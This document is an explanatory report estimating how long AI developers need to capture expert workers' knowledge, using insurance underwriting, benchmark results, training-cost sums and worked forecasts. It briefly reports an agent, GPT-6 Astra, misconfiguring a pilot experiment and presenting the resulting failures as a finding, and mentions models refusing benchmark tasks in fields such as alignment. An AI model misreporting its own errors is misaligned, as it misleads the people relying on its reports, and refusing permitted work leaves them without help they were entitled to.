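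It would be unwise to apply the 35% directly to an insurer, because managers made up 72% of the sample and survey-takers may not behave like underwriters. But the experiment is a good reason to ask how much of an expert's work happens on personal phones and in private chats. About 60% of the participants said their unofficial messages contained information relevant to their work.

### When one willing expert is enough

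O'Connor argues that tacit knowledge will give many workers more leverage than they expect. A century ago, the engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor sent managers onto factory floors with stopwatches to record what workers knew, and strikes followed. She says employers can't train specialised AI that way because they need employees' consent and active help. If she is right, experienced underwriters could ask for better pay or a say in how the insurer uses the agent.

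Meta's case counts partly against her, since the company began recording without consent. An OECD survey cited by Cullen and colleagues also found that 90% of US firms that collect data on their workers let nobody opt out. But logging clicks doesn't make anyone explain a decision, write a rubric or compare two quotes carefully, and an insurer needs willing underwriters for those tasks.

It may not need many of them, though. In the economists' model, a worker's later wage is

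$$w = \gamma \max(0,\ \theta - \alpha)$$

where $\theta$ is what she produces, $\alpha$ is what the firm could produce without her by using AI trained on earlier recordings, and $\gamma$ is the share she can bargain for. Suppose $\theta$ is 100 and $\gamma$ is a half, so that without AI she earns 50. If 40 underwriters all know the same things and an AI trained on any one of them reaches 60, her wage falls to 20 as soon as one colleague cooperates. The other 39 gain nothing by refusing.

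If each underwriter instead knows something different and contributes 1.5 to that 60, one colleague's cooperation lowers her wage only to 49.25. Refusing to cooperate then has some value, but each person who gives in leaves the others with less to protect, so more of them may give in too. Keeping know-how out of the records also takes effort, and the model implies that people will stop making that effort once their colleagues have taught the AI most of what the group knows.

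A developer can estimate which case applies from the number of experts it needs. If each of 40 underwriters has a 10% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one agrees is

$$1 - 0.9^{40} \approx 98.5\%$$

but the chance that at least five agree is only about 37%. One or two volunteers could state many of the rules that underwriters share, and a developer can hire retired underwriters if none of the current staff will help. For judgement learned from cases, it needs volume. In the earlier example, 40 underwriters took a year to supply 2,000 examples of a case that each met about once a week. If only ten take part, that becomes four years. And if one person handles all the insurer's fishing fleets, no colleague can replace her, so she has the kind of leverage O'Connor describes.

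About 70% of the participants who were asked wanted the right to sell their own work data. Cullen and colleagues show that this could hurt workers. When their knowledge overlaps completely, each sale weakens everyone else's position, and all of them can end up worse off than if the AI didn't exist. Workers do better in the model if they own the data as a group and the firm can't use any of it without the group's agreement. The model leaves out disagreements within the group, such as whether the best underwriter should get more, and the possibility that the developer hires a retired underwriter instead.

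In the model, employers also have a reason to care about trust. If workers can withhold knowledge without hurting themselves, the firm gets poorer work now and no useful AI later, so it can gain by promising not to train on their data at all. O'Connor similarly expects companies with bad workplace relations to struggle. Announcing layoffs in the same week as the recording probably didn't help Meta.

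### Why a correction can't be withdrawn

An underwriter who starts by helping and then changes her mind may find that it is too late. Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise capture in workplace AI*, follow a single correction through a company's systems. Their example is constructed, but each step is an established technique. A customer support worker rejects the AI's draft reply and writes one that grants a customer in hardship an approved exception. After that:

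1. The system logs both replies, along with who made the change.
2. A quality team approves the new reply as a model answer, and the assistant can look it up in similar cases.
3. The company pairs the two replies as an example of a worse and a better answer.
4. It trains an adapter, a small add-on to the model, on many such pairs.
5. It builds the adapter into the next version of the assistant.

At the first two steps the company can still find the worker's reply and delete it, provided it has kept track of the copies. Training the adapter changes that. A common kind of adapter alters a block of the model's internal numbers $W$ to

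$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are much smaller blocks that the training adjusts. Every worker's corrections push on the same numbers in $B$ and $A$, so no part of them belongs to her. The company can remove the whole adapter, along with everybody else's contributions, or it can train a new one without her examples. Methods for making a model forget particular material exist, but Ekelhart and colleagues point out that they can damage other abilities and that it is hard to verify whether they worked.

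Deleting records by a deadline doesn't remove what a model has already learned from them. A company may erase its logs after 90 days, as promised, and keep using a model it trained on them in the second week. If it then trains a successor on that model's answers, the successor learns from the worker's correction indirectly, without ever being trained on the correction itself.

The practical remedy is to record where each item came from as it enters the system, store general lessons separately from clients' details, and agree in advance what happens when somebody leaves. An insurer that does this could keep a promise to let its underwriters withdraw their material until a stated training date. Building the records takes time at the start of a project but may save time overall, because people who know they can't withdraw their material have good reason to negotiate hard before handing it over.

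### Legal limits

US law gives employers a lot of freedom to record and use data from their employees' work. Cullen and colleagues note that employees generally have no explicit right to the data their work generates, that employers own the copyright in what employees produce on the job, and that state privacy laws often exclude employment data, though California's does not. Some states, including New York, require employers to tell staff about electronic monitoring. Others, including California, require everyone on a confidential call to consent to its recording, which matters for an underwriter's calls with brokers. Unions can also negotiate limits. In 2023 the Screen Actors Guild won a contract that stops studios from training AI avatars on recordings of actors without consent.

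In the United States, a commercial insurer's contracts are probably the main constraint on how it can use clients' data. Federal financial privacy rules mostly protect people who buy insurance for themselves or their households. However, a factory's claims history may include injured workers' medical details, which other laws can protect.

European rules are much stricter. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an employer needs a lawful basis for recording staff and may collect only what its purpose requires. Employees' consent is an unreliable basis because they may not feel free to refuse. In Germany, works councils, which represent employees, also have a say over technology that can monitor staff. Platformer reported that privacy and worker protection laws kept Meta from running its programme in Europe. An insurer might have more success if it recorded only its rating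 software and had the works council's agreement.

The GDPR also restricts using personal data for a new purpose, and it protects health data more strictly. A manufacturer's turnover isn't personal data, but the name and injuries of someone who claimed against it are. Exclusive models have an advantage here because the developer can act on the insurer's instructions, whereas a developer that trains its own product on the same files needs its own legal justification.

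None of this gives European workers much control over a finished model. According to Ekelhart and colleagues, the GDPR's right to take one's data elsewhere covers personal data that the person provided, not what a system inferred from it. The right to erasure has exceptions, such as when the law requires a company to keep records. Tech Policy Press' *Meta's Worker Surveillance Tests EU Rules on AI and Labor* argues that EU rules protect individuals and were never designed for workers whose data trains models that may make their jobs redundant.

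### Delays to allow for

Nobody has published figures on how long these negotiations take, so the ranges below are judgements. They apply if the stages happen one after another.

| Stage | Cooperative industry | Resistant industry |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a firm that agrees in principle | 1–2 months | 6–12 months |
| Contract, legal and security review | 2–3 months | 4–9 months |
| Reaching terms with staff | 0–1 month | 3–6 months |
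| Joining up scattered records | 1–3 months | 4–9 months |
| **Total** | **4–9 months** | **17–36 months** |

In the cooperative case, a firm wants the agent for its own use, keeps the model to itself and can offer its staff something in return. American firms with tidy records would be at the lower end of the range. In the resistant case, firms see their files as their main advantage, and employees are organised or protected by European law.

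The first row depends heavily on how many firms the developer approaches at once. If each firm takes four months to answer and one in five agrees, a developer who asks one at a time will wait 20 months on average for the first yes. Asking ten at once gives an 89% chance of at least one yes within four months. But one yes provides only a single insurer's files, and an agent for the whole occupation would need files from several insurers.

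Developers can do other work while they wait, such as hiring retired underwriters or building a practice environment, so only waiting that holds up training should count as delay. A suspension like Meta's would add nearly three months at least, and the insurer would also have to win back the trust of employees whose data it had lost control of.

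## Testing whether an agent has learned the job

Once an insurer has agreed and a developer has trained an agent, someone has to decide whether the agent has learned the job and the timing can end. Only testing on real work can show whether it decides cases as well as a fully trained underwriter, but such testing is slow and expensive, so developers start with set tasks, then try simulated offices and projects that clients once paid for. An agent can do very well on these early tests and still lack much of what the underwriter knows.

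### Set tasks

GDPval, the OpenAI test in which experts compare a model's work with a professional's, is the best-known example. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 had matched the professionals and Claude Opus 4.6 was probably ahead of them, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). Yet AI's effect on the economy remained muted. The article attributes this gap to the need to run tests quickly and often, which limits test makers to tidy tasks with a clear end.

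For an underwriter's job, a task of this kind might supply a submission, the guidelines and the claims history, and require a quote. Whoever prepared the task has already worked out which documents matter and included them, so the agent doesn't need the underwriter's knowledge of what to look for. In an ordinary week, the underwriter has to notice for herself that a letter is missing.

Current models look much weaker on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks from the research firm SemiAnalysis. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 16.4% for Claude Fable 5.2. Kan and colleagues chose 11 fields where they expect the strongest models to matter most, such as chip design, finance and law, and deliberately left out industries like government and real estate. The tasks are very hard, and the best model scored only 12% when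 the test came out in November 2026.

The marking also lowers the scores. In law and finance, GDPx gives no credit for a partly correct answer. If a task has $k$ requirements and an agent meets each one with probability $q$, independently of the others, it meets them all with probability

$$q^k$$

If failures were independent, an agent that meets 90% of requirements would fully complete only about 12% of tasks with 20 requirements. Real failures tend to occur together, which makes the gap between the two rates smaller. Passing a task only when every requirement is met is closer to how an insurer would judge the work, since a quote without the flood exclusion is bad even if the price is right.

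Models also lose marks when they refuse tasks. Safety filters stop Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra from attempting some tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, the field that tries to make AI behave as intended. Kan and colleagues therefore publish another ranking that excludes those fields and gives part marks, and they think either ranking could be called correct. An insurer should count refusals separately, because an agent that refuses a submission from a fireworks maker may know how to price it, though someone else still has to do the work.

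### Simulated offices

In a simulated office, the agent has to find the material and operate the software itself. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task in simulated timings. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes.

Claims about what agents can't do with office software go out of date quickly. In the February article, Epoch AI's Anson Ho describes asking Claude to move an article from Google Docs to a newsletter site. Claude scrolled down the page and read the text one screenshot at a time. ChatGPT's browser agent copied the main text but made up the footnotes. Ho's test differed from OSWorld 2.0, so comparing the two results doesn't give a rate of progress. Still, a forecaster should check the date of any such failure before relying on it.

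An insurer can plant problems in a simulation and count how many the agent finds. The simulated broker might answer a question the agent didn't ask, or a folder might hold two versions of the buildings list. The insurer can also run the same case 50 times to see whether the agent handles it reliably. But simulations contain only the problems somebody thought to plant, so they are better for testing rules that underwriters can state than for testing judgement they can't explain.

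### Projects that clients paid for

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built from real freelance work, most of it done by people the researchers recruited through the hiring website Upwork. Each of the 240 projects, which ranged from architecture to data analysis, came with the brief, the files needed and the finished work. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200.

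Evaluators compared the AI's work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. The researchers had first tried detailed rubrics but found that work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design. An insurer that tests its agent with a rubric its underwriters wrote runs the same risk.

The evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time, which is less reassuring than it sounds. The best agent completed only 2.5% of the projects. If two evaluators each passed 2.5% of the work at random, they would agree

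$$0.975^2 + 0.025^2 \approx 95\%$$

of the time. An insurer should therefore check its reviewers on a batch with plenty of both good and bad decisions.

The 2.5% score dates from October 2025 and is too old to use as an estimate for current models, which are much stronger. The Center for AI Safety, which helped build the index, has since reported that AI can automate significantly more digital work. The score is still useful for comparing tests, because models from the same period nearly matched people on GDPval.

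Even this test leaves out some of an underwriter's work. The researchers excluded projects that required dealing with other people, as well as work whose results take time to appear, and underwriting involves both.

The index also measures how much money an agent would save, which can differ a lot from the share of projects it completes. If project $i$ costs $h_i$ when a person does it and $a_i$ when an agent does, with $a_i$ infinite if the agent fails, the saving is

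$$1 - \frac{\sum_i \min(h_i, a_i)}{\sum_i h_i}$$

Suppose an insurer handles 80 simple files at $50 each and 20 difficult ones at $500 each. An agent that does all the simple files at almost no cost completes 80% of the files but saves only about 29% of the total cost.

### Real work beside an employee

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work. In February, Ho gave agents three of his tasks, and they failed all of them. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, later used a larger set of regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and marked the results as they would an employee's. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the rubric on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised all of their work if a person had submitted it.

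*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) compared six models in November and found that none met Epoch's standard for employees. The six included the two newest leaders, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure that combines many other tests.

While running a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' output too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. An experienced researcher would have suspected the set-up. Similarly, if rating software failed to load a building, an underwriting agent might conclude that the building carried no risk.

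Epoch's average slightly understates what the models can do. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and staff now partly automate that step. A developer tracking progress at an insurer should keep tasks the agent has mastered in the total, or the score may not rise as the agent takes over more of the job.

The final test is a trial on new submissions as they arrive. The agent may need to ask the broker questions, so it can't just work in the background. The insurer could assign some files to the agent at random and have an underwriter approve each message before it goes out. She should record any help she gives and how long it takes. Senior reviewers would then judge the decisions without knowing whether a person or the agent made them.

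This takes a lot of files. If reviewers accept a share $p$ of underwriters' decisions, and the insurer wants to rule out that the agent's share is lower by $d$ or more, it needs roughly

$$n = 2p(1-p)\left(\frac{2.5}{d}\right)^2$$

files from the agent and as many from underwriters. (The 2.5 gives an agent that is really as good as the underwriters about an 80% chance of passing, and one that is worse by $d$ about a 5% chance.) With $p$ at 90% and $d$ at five percentage points, $n$ is 450. At 50 files a week from each side, the trial would last nine weeks. Ruling out a gap of two points would take more than a year.

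### Why the scores are so far apart

| Test | Material the agent receives | What the score counts | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | A defined request | Experts' comparisons with a professional's work | Parity with experts by February 2026 |
| GDPx | Very hard specialist tasks | Fully correct answers in law and finance | 19.3% in November 2026 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | A computer to operate | Performance on computer tasks | 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra in 2026 |
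| Remote Labor Index | A whole freelance project | Work a reasonable client would accept | 2.5% in October 2025 |
| Epoch AI's staff tasks | Regular work at one organisation | Share of the rubric met | 65% in October 2026, all needing revision |

A forecaster can't average these percentages or treat any of them as the share of a job that AI can do. The 65% measures parts of tasks, while the 2.5% measures whole projects. Hong and colleagues add that models may be satisfying the easier rubric items first, in which case the remaining 35% could take longer than the first 65%.

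The amount of context the agent receives also matters, particularly for tacit knowledge. At Epoch, the models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on picking up patterns from examples. Fable 5.1 was given many samples of graphics in Epoch's house style, but no written guidance on how much to leave out, and it produced a cluttered chart where Epoch's designer made a simple one.

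### Jobs that nobody has tested

Existing tests cover little of most jobs. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, published in October 2026, matches 29 tests to the government's list of occupations. It finds that 208 of 923 occupations have at least one task with five or more test questions. It counts 924 of 18,797 tasks as covered, or about 5%. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

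Mercor supplies experts, so it gains if AI developers build more tests. Some of its choices also make the gaps in coverage look bigger. It capped the number of tests per family of jobs, left out tests that leading models have already mastered, and required public examples for all tests except its own APEX tests. It acknowledges that any incomplete list understates coverage and calls the results provisional.

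The pattern is still believable. The 29 tests cover many of lawyers' tasks but hardly any done by legal secretaries or court clerks, whose work is similarly exposed to AI. In business and finance, the group of occupations that includes underwriters, 33 of 48 occupations have some coverage, but for any one of them that may mean only one task out of 20. An insurer will therefore almost certainly have to write its own test.

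### AI research, where developers employ the experts

AI companies can study their own AI researchers without another firm's permission. They already hold the researchers' code and records, and can ask them questions at any time. The companies' experience therefore shows what remains difficult even with this access.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) measures how often agents finish the tasks the company's researchers give them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents finished an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human help in October, up from 23% in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The results varied widely by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems,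 but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If they delegated only those two kinds of work, and monitoring rose from 20% to 50% of the total, the average success rate would climb from 36% to 52% even if the agents had not improved. An insurer would see the same effect if its underwriters learned to give the agent only easy renewals.

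The amount of human help matters too. OpenAI's September report, an earlier one in the same series, found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks during the previous six months. An AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with unclear outcomes.

The September report also contains some evidence that agents have captured local knowledge. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours for researchers with broken experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team has stopped holding them. Posts also declined in one of the main channels where researchers ask other teams for technical help. Staff say agents are very good at fixing problems with the company's internal systems, which outsiders know little about. An insurer could similarly count how often junior underwriters still take questions to senior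 colleagues, which is hard to skew by choosing convenient test cases.

Agents' research judgement is harder to assess. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that researchers OpenAI interviewed criticised it. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

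Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested one part of that judgement, the choice of experiments. They wrote eight research problems, such as selecting training text for a language model, and recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem. The expert or model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude, while the same AI programmer wrote all the code. Everyone had up to 40 hours on one high-end chip. The measure was how much computing a model needed to match the best expert's score:

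$$m = \frac{\text{computing the expert needed}}{\text{computing the model needed}}$$

Claude Opus 5.5 reached $m = 2.3$, so it needed less than half as much computing as the best expert. Because there were so few problems, the true $m$ could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37. The leading models' $m$ had doubled about every three months since December 2025. But when Jaffe and Sherburn ignored computing and compared only final scores, the models' results relative to the experts' doubled every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. A forecaster who saw only one of these trends could badly misjudge the pace of progress.

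TasteVal shows that agents can learn a judgement experts find hard to explain, at least when somebody has set the problem and each experiment soon produces a score. It doesn't test whether agents can choose problems worth solving. In Epoch AI's tests of models on its staff's work, Hong and colleagues found that the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into practical experiments.

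Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to The Rundown AI, METR separately found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. METR's finding didn't come from a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

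For a job like underwriting, this experience suggests forecasting each task separately. Monitoring a training run and writing serving code belong to the same occupation, but agents succeed at one about three times as often as at the other. The experience also suggests that gaining access to experts won't immediately lead to capturing their knowledge, since this gap exists at a company with full access to its own experts. Research has another advantage over underwriting because many experiments give an answer within hours. But the comparison doesn't set an upper limit on how well an underwriting agent could perform, because that agent doesn't have to plan original research.

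### Signs of false capture

False capture occurs when an agent appears to have learned a job but hasn't. Ford may have had this problem with its automated quality systems. According to The Straits Times, the company rehired veteran engineers to improve them.

The systems may have lacked the veterans' know-how, but poor cameras or badly labelled examples could also explain the result. A company in Ford's position could find out by setting aside a batch of known defects and testing the system on them before the veterans start work and again afterwards. If the system improves mainly on the kinds of defect the veterans explained, missing know-how was probably the cause. The company should also record how many faults the veterans catch themselves, since their presence could improve the product without improving the system.

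Missed exceptions are an early sign of false capture. If 5% of submissions contain something unusual, an agent can mishandle every one of them and still score 95%. An insurer can test for this by changing one fact in a file and checking whether the agent's decision changes as it should. For example, if a business's opening date is changed from 2010 to three years ago, the agent should stop asking for five years of claims.

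Such tests need plenty of unusual files. If an agent handles $n$ of them without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as about

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

at the usual 95% confidence level. Fifty correct decisions on unusual factories would therefore leave open an error rate of 6%. The insurer must also keep these files away from the developer, or the agent may learn the answers. TasteVal does something similar by hiding the final test score from the model during its experiments.

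Poor outcomes despite good scores are another sign. Reward hacking can cause this, but an agent that prices honestly can have the same trouble. Suppose the agent and a rival insurer both quote the right price on average, with independent errors that follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the customer takes the cheaper quote, the winning price is too low by an average of

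$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 0.56\sigma$$

With errors of 10%, the policies that either insurer sells are underpriced by about 5.6% on average, although a test on old files would show an average error of zero. Human underwriters have the same problem, so the insurer should compare the agent's accepted quotes with the underwriters' accepted quotes. It should also check whether brokers have started sending the agent more of the risks that the agent underprices. The insurer can do both long before the claims come in.

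An agent may also do well at one insurer and badly at the next. This is false capture only if the developer claimed that the agent had learned the whole occupation, rather than just the job at the first insurer. Even experienced people normally do somewhat worse at first when they change employer. The second insurer can give the agent its guidelines and the same introduction as a new hire, then test it again after a few weeks of corrections. If the agent recovers about as fast as an experienced hire, it mainly lacked local knowledge. If it keeps applying the first insurer's habits after colleagues have corrected them, it probably learned those habits without the judgement behind them.

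## Turning the estimates into a forecast

A live trial comes at the end of a schedule that began when the developer first asked an insurer for help. To forecast when an agent will have learned a job, a forecaster estimates each part of that schedule and adds the parts up:

$$T = A + C + k(t + e)$$

$T$ is the total time in months, $A$ is the time needed to get access to people and files, and $C$ is the time needed to collect enough material. The agent then goes through $k$ rounds, each with $t$ months of training and $e$ months of testing. It usually needs several rounds, because each test reveals something the material didn't cover.

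This sum is too long if some of the work overlaps. Retired underwriters can write practice tasks while the insurer's lawyers are still reading the contract. If recording takes $C_r$ months and writing takes $C_w$, the first two terms become

$$\max(A + C_r,\ C_w)$$

so the writing delays the project only if it takes longer than the negotiation and the recording together.

Spending more shortens some parts far more than others. A developer can hire more people to write tasks, until it runs short of reviewers, and can rent more chips for training. It can record more underwriters if more are willing, but it can't bring the January renewals forward. Access is harder to speed up. A better offer may win over the insurer's executives, but the security team and the staff representatives still have to agree. Testing is also hard to speed up, because a trial needs several hundred real submissions and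 brokers send them at their own pace.

### What the training would cost

The number of jobs a developer can work on at once depends partly on what each one costs. Written practice tasks are the easiest material to price. The calculation uses six numbers, three of which are guesses:

- An occupation has about 20 kinds of task, since O\*NET lists 18,797 task descriptions for 923 occupations.
- Each kind needs 500 practice tasks (a guess).
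- Transfer from other training saves half of them (a guess).
- A practice task costs $200 to $2,000, as Barber and Denain heard from people in the industry.
- An expert spends ten hours writing each one (a guess).
- Training on each one uses $2,400 of computing, by Mechanize's estimate.

The first number is fairly solid. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) drops the task descriptions that have no importance rating, along with 26 occupations that have no rated tasks, and the average is still about 20. One occupation therefore needs

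$$20 \times 500 \times (1 - 0.5) = 5{,}000$$

practice tasks. They would cost $1 million to $10 million, or about $0.9 billion to $9 billion for all 923 occupations. Writing them would take 50,000 hours, which is 100 experts working full time for about three months.

The bottom of the price range is too low to cover ten hours of expert work. At $200 a task, the expert would earn at most $20 an hour, but suppliers advertise $100 or more an hour for professionals. At $100 to $150 an hour, pay alone would come to $5 million to $7.5 million per occupation, so the upper half of the range is more realistic.

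Three months is also too short unless the developer has many reviewers. If each task takes three hours to review, ten reviewers working 30 hours a week would need 50 weeks. The developer would need 40 reviewers to keep up with the writers.

The writing for all 923 occupations would take about 46 million hours. Mercor, one of the largest suppliers of experts, pays its contractors more than $4 million a day. If all of that went to expert time at $100 an hour, it would buy 40,000 hours a day, enough to finish the writing in a little over three years. Several suppliers working at once could finish sooner.

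Computing may cost more than the tasks. Mechanize's founders, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, expected each attempt at a task to use about 500,000 tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads and writes. They priced these at $15 per million, and assumed 64 attempts per task and five training runs that reuse it:

$$0.5 \times 15 \times 64 \times 5 = 2{,}400 \text{ dollars}$$

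That adds $12 million per occupation, for a total of $13 million to $22 million each, or $12 billion to $20 billion for all the occupations.

This is probably too high for office work. The 500,000 tokens were a projection for August 2026. Attempts used about 100,000 tokens when the projection was made, and that number was growing fivefold a year. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026), successful attempts at long office tasks typically used only 80,000 to 100,000 tokens. At 100,000 tokens, computing costs $480 per task. The $15 was also the price customers paid to use Grok 4, and a developer may be able to run its own model for less.

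### How much the guesses matter

The evidence is mixed on whether 500 tasks would be enough. In the office-work experiment, training on 363 tasks in 27 categories, about 13 per category, improved a model. But improving a model takes much less data than bringing it up to the standard of a trained worker, and the fine-tuning experiments described earlier used thousands of examples to teach one narrow judgement.

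How much work transfer saves is equally hard to estimate. The same experiment contained no software engineering tasks, yet the model got better at software engineering. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) also trained a model on professional workflows, and the model's scores rose on five outside tests, two of them in software engineering. Some of the gain may have come from training that encouraged the model to attempt and finish more tasks.

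*Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) found the opposite with written procedures that agents had refined through experience. A procedure for handling PDF files raised scores by 6 to 12 points in the professional role it came from, but lowered them by about 5 to 7.5 points in another role. Neither kind of experiment measures how many fewer examples an agent needs because of transfer. Half is a reasonable middle value for general office skills but too generous for local knowledge.

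The table shows what happens when one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption changed | Practice tasks per occupation | Tasks and computing, per occupation | All 923 occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | $13–22 million | $12–20 billion |
| Attempts use 100,000 tokens | 5,000 | $3–12 million | $3–11 billion |
| Nothing transfers | 10,000 | $26–44 million | $24–41 billion |
| Tasks are four times as long | 5,000 | $52–88 million | $48–81 billion |
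| Physical tasks left out | 2,800 on average | $7–12 million | $7–11 billion |

Longer tasks raise the total most, because that row is based on the assumption that price and computing both grow in proportion to length. They also take four times as much of the experts' time, so the same 100 people would need a year. Splitting the work more finely could be just as expensive. The researchers who divided O\*NET's tasks into subtasks found about five per task, and if every subtask needed its own 500 practice tasks, the bill would be five times as large.

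The last row uses a figure from *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026), in which a language model classified 43.9% of O\*NET tasks as needing a human body or something like it. Leaving these tasks out makes the project cheaper only because it then covers only part of many jobs. An agent can't learn physical work such as bricklaying in a simulated office, and robots would need a separate calculation.

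A developer might also avoid much of the writing by generating tasks automatically. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) argues that human demonstrations "do not scale across hundreds of occupations" and that real office work is proprietary. Its developers therefore built a system that generates office tasks across 11 industries and 12 types of work. These tasks should give agents good practice with spreadsheets and scattered files, but they are much less likely to supply an underwriter's unwritten judgement, which the system cannot include unless somebody puts it in.

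A large developer could afford even the more expensive versions. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026, which is close to the top of the basic estimate for all occupations. The smallest occupation that Mercor plots by wage bill in its study of test coverage pays its American workers a total of $500 million a year, and $22 million is less than 5% of that. Mercor finds that test makers have concentrated on occupations with large wage bills. If developers do the same with training, they will get to small specialist occupations last.

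Set tests add very little. Epoch AI's Anson Ho estimates that paying experts to do GDPval's 1,320 tasks cost about $700,000, at seven hours per task and $75 an hour. GDPval covers 44 occupations, so at that rate, covering all 923 would cost about $15 million. But Ho thinks that building and reviewing the tasks pushed GDPval's real cost into the millions.

None of these totals includes the cost of getting access to firms or learning what is specific to each one. They show that a developer could afford to teach an agent the general part of most office jobs, but they are little help in forecasting how soon it would finish.

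### Two worked forecasts

The first forecast is for the commercial underwriter at one insurer, and the second is for a customer-support agent who answers a software company's customers by text chat. Both projects start in December 2026 and use current training methods. The inputs are judgements based on the evidence in earlier sections, and a forecaster with better numbers should use those instead.

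For the underwriter, access takes 4 months in the low case and 36 months in the high case, which are the two ends of the earlier estimates. The middle case uses 13 months, halfway between the slowest cooperative insurer and the quickest resistant one.

Collection depends on the least common kind of case that the agent has to handle itself. Suppose each of 40 underwriters meets such a case 25 times a year and refers most of the rarer ones to someone senior. With $N$ for the examples needed and $s$ for the share that transfer saves, the earlier formula for collection time gives

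$$C = 12 \times \frac{N(1-s)}{40 \times 25} \text{ months}$$

In the low case, the agent needs 500 examples and transfer halves the number to collect, so collection takes 3 months. In the middle case, it needs 2,000 and transfer again halves the number to collect, so collection takes 12 months. In the high case, it needs 4,000 and nothing transfers, so collection takes 48 months.

Each round includes a month of training and repairs, plus the nine-week trial described earlier. In the high case only half as many submissions arrive, so the trial takes about four months. The forecast allows two rounds in the low case, four in the middle case and six in the high case.

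Customer support is easier in nearly every respect. The company already has its chats, which record nearly all of the work. Collection is therefore mostly cleaning and labelling, unless the agent also has to learn from phone calls nobody recorded. A trial can gather hundreds of chats in days, and the company soon learns whether customers come back with the same problem. Access is also quicker when all the records are in one system, but a company can still refuse or be slow to agree.

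| Months | Underwriter: low | Middle | High | Support agent: low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 4 | 13 | 36 | 3 | 7 | 17 |
| Collection | 3 | 12 | 48 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Rounds of training and testing | 2 × 3 = 6 | 4 × 3 = 12 | 6 × 5 = 30 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 4 × 1 = 4 | 6 × 2 = 12 |
| **Total** | **13** | **37** | **114** | **6** | **13** | **35** |
| Largest part | Training and testing | Access, narrowly | Collection | Access | Access | Access |

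With the other parts at their middle values, raising collection from its low to its high estimate adds 45 months to the underwriter's total. Doing the same for access adds 32 months, and for the rounds 24. For the support agent, access adds 14 months, the rounds add 10 and collection adds 5. The underwriter's forecast would therefore benefit most from a better estimate of how many examples the agent needs, while the support agent's would benefit most from finding out how willing companies are to give access.

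The low and high totals are unlikely, because every part would have to go well, or every part badly. A fairer range comes from giving each low and high value a 25% chance and each middle value a 50% chance, then calculating the total for each of the 27 combinations. If the parts are independent, the underwriting project has an even chance of finishing within 46 months, or by about October 2030, and roughly an 80% chance of taking between 22 and 82 months. The support project has an even chance of finishing within about 16 months, and roughly an 80% chance of taking between 9 and 25 months.

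The underwriter's 46 months is longer than the middle case of 37 because collection can take 36 months more than its middle value but only 9 months less. The range should probably be wider, since an insurer that is slow to give access may also let the developer record fewer people.

In the middle case, extra money could speed up only about 16 of the underwriting project's 37 months, the 12 spent on collection and the 4 spent on training. Doing that work twice as fast would bring the total down to 29 months. Even if it took no time at all, access and trials would still take 21 months. Using old files in the early rounds and saving the live trial for the last one might save more time, at little cost.

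These totals also assume that nobody cancels the project. If insurers abandon such projects at the rate companies abandoned expert systems, about 20% a year, a 46-month project has a 43% chance of being finished. Starting the project at three insurers would raise the chance that at least one finishes to about 81%, if their decisions are independent.

A forecast of when the first developer will succeed should be earlier than a forecast for one project. If five developers started together and their delays were independent, there would be an even chance that the first finished within 28 months. In practice, developers use similar training methods, so if one needs 4,000 examples, the others probably will too. The median time to the first success is therefore likely to be between 28 and 46 months, before allowing for cancellations.

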